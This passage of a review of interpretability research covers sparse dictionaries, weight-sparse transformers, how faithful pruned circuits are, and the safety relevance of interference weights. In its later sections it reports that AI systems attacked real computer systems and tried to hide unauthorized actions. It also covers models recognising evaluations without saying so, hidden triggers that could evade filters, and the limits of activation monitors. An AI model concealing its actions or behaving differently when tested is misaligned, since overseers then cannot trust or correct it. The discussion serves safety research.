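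In a run with a median of about 100 connections per feature, many connections made sense. A feature for biographies, especially passages about education, had earlier sources that respond to "university" and "faculty". Other connections made less sense, such as a strong one to a feature for text after the letter "y" from a feature for text after words like "digital". A feature for capitalised words that follow "of" had 169 sources, most of which responded to "of" in different contexts. Drori's method had removed connections without finding the single "of" feature that would have made most of the remaining connections unnecessary.

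That failure may have a cause beyond the training method. Drori cites an argument by Bushnaq that some computations use a broad direction, such as "animal", while others use a narrow one, such as "elephant". A dictionary with both would count the same activity twice when rebuilding the activations, so ordinary training discourages this. Without the broad feature, any computation that uses the broad direction needs a connection from every individual animal's feature. Drori suggests Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features in nested groups, as a partial remedy.

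Many features died, meaning they stopped activating on any text. This also happened in the ordinary dictionaries, so the mask was not the only cause. Memory is a more serious limit. The mask for a pair of dictionaries with 4,096 features each has 16.8 million entries, and with a million features each it would have a trillion. Drori proposes learning the mask for only about 1,000 likely connections per feature, chosen by how often features occur together.

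The count of connections is also incomplete, because every feature receives an unmasked input from the start of the network and the method takes its attention patterns from the original model. Drori considers the results too ambiguous to say whether sparse connections are achievable, and expects clear gains in readability only below about 20 connections per feature. The experiment therefore doesn't show where the density comes from.

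Even if training succeeds, an accurate sparse description can still have the wrong structure. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting, where many different algorithms give the same sorted list. *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* demonstrates the problem on a small network that computes logical functions through known steps. A cross-layer transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that had the same behaviour. Drori's design might encourage this replacement, because a feature that reads directly from the start of the network uses none of its allowed connections. The ordinary reconstruction term should limit the effect, but nobody has measured by how much.

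### Transformers with almost no weights

Researchers can avoid an unfaithful dictionary by training the network itself to have mostly zero weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. Each neuron could read from and write to only a few residual stream channels, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept across many channels.

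Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of each model that still performed well when everything else was held at its average activation. These circuits had about 16 times fewer edges in sparse models than in dense models with the same overall prediction loss. When they removed the circuit and kept the rest of the model, performance on the task collapsed.

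The string circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to describe completely. One neuron in an early MLP is active on either kind of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it promotes the matching mark.

A pruned circuit leaves out edges that the task doesn't need, so Gao and colleagues also counted all the edges between the parts they had interpreted and the rest of the model.

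| Task | Parts interpreted | Edges to the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons and 2 attention channels | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Counting nested brackets | 6 channels | 283 |
| Remembering whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 attention channels | 100 |

The bracket task involves about 1,500 edges in all, of which 1,217 belong to parts left out of the description. Gao and colleagues were optimistic that someone could find the string circuit from the weights alone, without knowing the task, but thought this would be difficult for the other two. So even with almost every weight at zero, some circuits are readable only after pruning.

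Gao and colleagues also used the bracket circuit to predict an error. The model detects open brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is some evidence that ordinary models use a similar mechanism, although a different mechanism that weakens over long contexts could also cause it.

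### What the sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Setting more parameters to zero while keeping the total number fixed gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever approach the efficiency of dense ones.

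The gain from width fits the idea that a dense network is a compressed version of a much larger sparse one, with interference weights as a by-product. The experiment shows that a network can do these tasks with sparse connections, but it can't show that ordinary networks do them the same way, because a model trained to use few weights may learn a different algorithm. Gao and colleagues also say that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

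Sparse weights don't necessarily make a model easier to explain. In a comparison of sparse and dense vision models, the sparse circuits had about 2.5 times fewer edges but a similar or higher share of active nodes. Neither the neurons nor the SAE features of the sparse models were systematically easier to interpret.

### Small circuits that misdescribe a sparse model

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the OpenAI work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks about matching pronouns to names. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

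Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsensical task. After a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods", the correct next word was "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. It is mildly reassuring that the nonsensical task took more nodes, but if pruning can find a circuit for a rule the model never learned, it can also find a wrong circuit for one the model did learn.

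The circuits for real tasks had related problems. In one pronoun circuit, the full model attends strongly from the end of the sentence to the name. The pruned circuit attends equally to every word and works only because its remaining parts respond to almost nothing except names. In another circuit, a node separates questions from statements after pruning but doesn't separate them in the full model.

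Pruning could also produce a circuit that follows a different rule from the full model. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned using only sentences in which the two names had different genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by picking the gender opposite to the second name's. Of 100 runs that differed only in random starting point and data order, 77 reached the required accuracy, and many of those had learned this shortcut. On sentences with two names of the same gender, these circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability. The full model gave it 81 per cent on average, so that model must have been following the first name.

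A researcher who replied to the post had seen similar effects when pruning graphs built by parameter decomposition, and suggested that in a large network, a search can choose deletions whose effects cancel to produce the right answer. Normalisation can also make pruning misleading. Deleting most nodes shortens the final residual stream vector, and normalisation then scales up whatever is left, so a few weak contributions can decide the output. When Drori held the normalisation at its original values, the circuits became much larger, and they generalised better in one model and worse in another.

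These results are harder to transfer to the OpenAI work because Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their average. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but those needed around 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. The findings count against the pruning method, but Drori does not take them as evidence against training models with sparse weights. They leave the 16-fold difference in circuit size uncertain until someone measures it with a pruning method that has passed tests like these. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful, since their pruning does not search directly for whatever gives the right answer, but says someone should check.

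*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain one weight at a time instead of relying on task circuits. It covers one of the OpenAI coding models, one sparse and one dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70M as an ordinary model for comparison. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained, a far larger fraction than in the dense ones. This supports the claim that sparse training makes connections meaningful, whether or not the pruned circuits are right.

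### Connecting sparse models to ordinary ones

To study a dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse one alongside it. At each layer, small modules called bridges convert activations from one model to the other. The training loss is lower when a computation that starts in one model and finishes in the other still gives the dense model's predictions.

Gao and colleagues then changed a node in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, so that a double mark looked like a single one, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar change to a node that represents whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The two models therefore share at least some variables, and the dense model uses them. These tests don't establish whether the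 two models connect those variables in the same way, which is what matters for density.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains an existing model further until most of its attention links are zero. It compares attribution graphs from the resulting model with those from ordinary GPT-2 on ten prompts. Accounting for 90 per cent of the effect that one feature has on another through attention took 3.4 times fewer attention heads and 16.1 times fewer links between pairs of tokens in the sparse model.

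The extra training simplifies the routes behind each edge, so an edge that ordinary GPT-2 spreads over dozens of heads becomes easier to explain, but a graph could have just as many edges as before. The training also changes the model, so the simpler routes in the new version may not be the ones that GPT-2 used.

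## What a dense graph allows an explanation to claim

Sparse training either changes the network or risks a dictionary that misdescribes it. Researchers who want to explain an existing model therefore mostly still prune a dense graph. A short argument leads from there to a limit on what they can claim:

1. To explain a computation, a person needs units they can read and few enough connections to follow.
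2. Sparse dictionaries provide readable units, but their training does nothing to keep the connections few.
3. Even on a short prompt, the full graph has far too many connections for a person to follow.
4. A graph pruned to a readable size leaves out part of the computation.
5. So an explanation read from a pruned graph is partial, and it holds only for the prompt it came from.

The edge counts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and the measured losses from pruning support the middle steps of this argument well. Its starting assumptions about what a reader needs are easier to dispute, and how much its conclusion matters depends on what the explanation is for.

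### Dense graphs with short descriptions

A large set of connections is hard to follow if each one does something different. If the connections obey a simple rule, a reader can learn the rule instead of every connection.

In the one-layer model, for example, the feature for newlines in code has 1,024 weights directly from positions and another 4,096 from positions through the four attention heads. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* compares the two routes over 271 passages of text. When the direct route contributed one unit more, the attention route contributed about one unit less, and this relationship accounted for 91 per cent of the variation. A reader can therefore replace 5,120 weights with the statement that position adds roughly the same amount everywhere. Finding this required adding up both routes on real text, because no single edge shows it.

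The number of connections only roughly measures how hard a feature is to explain. A feature that averages 800 inputs is easier to explain than one that combines three inputs in a complicated nonlinear way. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own method, which looks for a short description of the parameters a model uses on each input. They call this a proxy for a short description of the computation, and say the field has no principled measure of how simple a component's computation is.

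A dense graph can be easy to explain if a rule can replace its individual weights. Nobody knows how much of the density in language models is of this kind. If many of the weights are small statistical corrections, each with its own value, no rule will replace them.

### Handing the graph to an AI reader

An AI system could read millions of edges, so a person might not need to follow the graph. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), AI agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model, and wrote a description of each one. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from deleting the neuron.

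These descriptions make testable predictions, so a person can use them without tracing any connections. A summary of a whole graph would have to pass similar tests and is harder to write. When Goel and colleagues gave Opus 4.7 lists of downstream connections, it did only somewhat better than chance at picking out the feature with a causal effect.

Interpretability methods can produce convincing results where there is nothing to find, so a fluent summary isn't enough to support an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several methods, including sparse autoencoders, gave plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing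 it against explicit alternatives. If an AI is summarising the graph, one such test would be to give it a graph with shuffled edges and see whether its summary sounds just as confident.

An AI reader also can't recover information the graph lacks. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that their attribution graphs record how strongly one component influenced another, but not the function that connects them. Nobody could calculate the model's output from such a graph alone. The edges can also be wrong. If an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a tiny change in an upstream component barely affects the head, so a gradient assigns that component little influence even when deleting it would matter a lot.

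### Units chosen by what the network computes

The argument also assumes that sparse features are suitable units and that only their connections are a problem. But a dictionary trained on activations learns how the activations vary, which may differ from what later layers use.

Suppose a model represents ten languages and ten topics, and its later layers use the two separately. A dictionary could use 20 features, with two active on each token. It could also use 100 features, such as "French text about sport", with only one active on each token, and the sparsity penalty favours this version. A later feature that depends only on the text being French would then need ten connections, one from each French feature. With 20 later features, one for each language and one for each topic, the graph would have 200 connections instead of 20.

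On a single prompt, both versions have two edges, because one active source drives two targets in one version and two active sources drive one target each in the other. But with the larger dictionary, the graphs for a French sports report and a French contract would share no source features, so a reader comparing them could miss that the model handles French the same way in both.

Activations can also contain structure that the model never uses. If ten neurons together approximate the square of a number, and the next layer uses only one weighted sum of them, the other nine directions still vary with the input. A dictionary trained on those neurons would probably include features for those directions, and the connections of those features would look complicated but explain little.

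Transcoders avoid this problem because their target is the MLP's output. But Bushnaq and colleagues object that a transcoder is much wider than the MLP it replaces and often uses different nonlinear units, so it can compute the same output in ways the MLP could not. Their method, parameter decomposition, avoids this because any combination of its pieces is a set of weights that the original architecture could have.

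For each token, an auxiliary network gives every piece an importance $g$ between 0 and 1. The model then runs with each piece multiplied by

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r ,$$

where $r$ can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays at full strength, while a piece with importance 0 can have any strength, and the output should stay nearly the same throughout. An earlier version of the method tried only random values of $r$ and had no adversarial search.

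Without this requirement, a decomposition could give each training input its own component, fitted to reproduce the model's output on that input and marked as unimportant on all others. The result would be very sparse and perfectly accurate, but it would only be a lookup table. Letting the unimportant components take any strength rules this out, because components made for other inputs would then interfere.

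The same requirement could let explanations cover more than one prompt. If one set of pieces is enough for the first input and another set is enough for the second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. Explanations of many prompts could then be combined into an account of the model. Attribution graphs built from transcoders have no such guarantee. Parameter decomposition provides it only in part so far, since a long adversarial search can still ruin the output by changing only pieces marked as unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough to combine explanations this way.

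Graphs of these units also need pruning. For a prompt where the model should close an angle bracket, Bushnaq and colleagues drew a graph of 14 components and describe the full graph as far more intricate. The small graph does contain important parts, since removing either of two MLP components lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.158 or 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative activations to get a clear effect, so it is encouraging that plain deletion worked here, though this is one prompt in a small model.

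Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) combine the two approaches in *Weights Read and Write Features*. Many different sets of pieces can add up to the same weights, so they tie each piece to the activation features it reads or writes. They demonstrated the method on Qwen-3-8B, which is more than a hundred times the size of the model Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Tying pieces to activation features may make the method easier to scale, but it could also bring back faults from the way those features were found.

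Others think the model's own neurons may be good enough. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model, were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Tigges and colleagues found that deleting the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each pass through their language model raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent.

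If these results hold widely, researchers could have readable units without training a dictionary. But the results cover how readable the neurons are and how few of them matter at once, not how many connections there are between them, so a graph of neurons could be as dense as a graph of features.

### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

Ameisen and colleagues study single prompts, where inactive features contribute nothing and most interference drops out. This approach suits questions about why a model gave a particular answer. To show that the model used a path on a given prompt, a researcher needs to find the path and confirm it with an intervention. Missing edges limit how much of the answer the path explains, but they don't make the path less real.

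Partial knowledge can also be enough to change a model. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece of their model's weights that is active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley. They replaced the direction it writes with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. They compared this manual edit with LoRA adapters, which are small additions to a weight matrix learned from examples. Adapters trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the edit on the surrounding text, but not elsewhere. Adapters trained on 947 examples had fewer in both places. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this task because few pieces seemed to be involved, so other edits may be harder.

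Showing that a mechanism is absent is much harder. Suppose a researcher wants to establish that signs of being tested never affect a model's answer. On the prompt studied, a feature for these signs has an activation of 0.2 and a weight of 2 to a later feature, so it contributes 0.4 to that feature's total input of 30, and pruning removes the edge. On another prompt, the same feature has an activation of 10 and contributes 20, so its small share on the first prompt doesn't limit its share on others.

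A pruned graph can sometimes support a negative claim about a single prompt. Suppose the pruned edges into an inactive feature, including any from error nodes, add up to at most 3 in absolute value, and the remaining edges leave the feature 8 below its threshold. The feature would then be inactive with or without the pruned edges. This reasoning requires adding up the pruned edges, and it holds only for the activations on that prompt.

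Testing more prompts helps, but the result depends on which prompts researchers choose. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this concern about the neuron results from Tigges and colleagues. An original hope for mechanistic interpretability was to reveal problems before anyone encountered them in use, and a description fitted to familiar text may miss them.

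Olah and colleagues want an account that covers every input, which would have to rely on weights that are the same on every prompt. They think interference may be the fundamental obstacle. They also worry that billions of features will be necessary, and cross-layer transcoders already have tens of millions. A dictionary of a billion features would have up to $10^{18}$ pairs to sort into real connections and interference. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* calls identifying interference "necessary but not sufficient" for reading global circuits, because its one-layer model still had tens of millions of useful weights.

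### Whether interference matters for a model's aims

The sorting would be less useful if the discarded weights mattered for safety. Olah and colleagues think researchers can probably ignore interference when they study alignment, meaning whether a model's aims match what its developers intended. But they are not fully convinced, and they say the claim deserves serious scrutiny. They also suggest that whether a whole model can be explained may depend on whether the claim is true.

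The main reason to accept the claim is that training does not reward keeping interference weights. A consistent aim, such as deceiving the user, would presumably require many connections that work together across situations, and scattered noise is unlikely to provide them. But interference does affect behaviour, and may be one cause of adversarial examples. A model with acceptable aims could still do something harmful because an attacker found an input that made small errors add up. Anyone deciding whether a model is safe to release would therefore have to consider interference, even if it could be ignored when judging only the model's aims.

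Bushnaq and colleagues describe a similar effect when an adversary chooses which components to remove. Suppose 400 inactive circuits each contribute 0.05 to a total, half positively and half negatively. Their contributions cancel, and even with random signs the sum would typically be about 1 in magnitude. An adversary who removes the negative ones leaves a total of 10. Bushnaq and colleagues regard such cases as extremely rare in practice, because the choice has to match the noise on a particular input. Someone editing a model to remove its knowledge of biology, for example, is very unlikely to make such a choice by accident, but an attacker searching for failures has a reason to look for one.

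Interference is also hard to distinguish from a real mechanism that training rarely used. Suppose a hidden trigger appears once in 10 billion tokens, and a weight changes the output by 5 nats each time. Its average effect is $5 \times 10^{-10}$ nats per token. In the one-layer model, the cutoff that removed 85 per cent of the weights was about $8 \times 10^{-10}$, so it would remove this weight too. The 537 million tokens used to estimate the effects would have only about a one in twenty chance of containing the trigger. A filter based on average effects could therefore delete the kind of connection that safety investigators are looking for. Measuring the effects on suspicious prompts would help only if the investigators already knew what to suspect.

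### Tools that do not need the whole graph

Some researchers no longer make a full account of a model their main goal. The long-term aim of Anthropic's interpretability team had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team spent the past year moving towards work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being evaluated, where adding a direction to the model's activations worked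 better than more complex methods.

Lindsey's reasons for the change of priorities are partly about urgency. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide unauthorized actions, and investigators need to know what the models were computing at the time. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading a model's written reasoning may miss more. Lindsey also says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The change is therefore some evidence about how hard the problem is, but it doesn't show that density is the cause.

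Translating activations into text has proved easier. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together, one to turn an activation vector into a text description and the other to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewards a match between the rebuilt vector and the original. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model recognised that it was being evaluated without saying so, and the auditors checked these findings with independent methods. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than the baselines.

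This approach avoids the density problem because it describes the model's state at one point and leaves out how earlier features produced it. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They also have trouble with negative claims. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction of the activation but doesn't require them to list everything it contains, so a description that never mentions an evaluation is weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised one.
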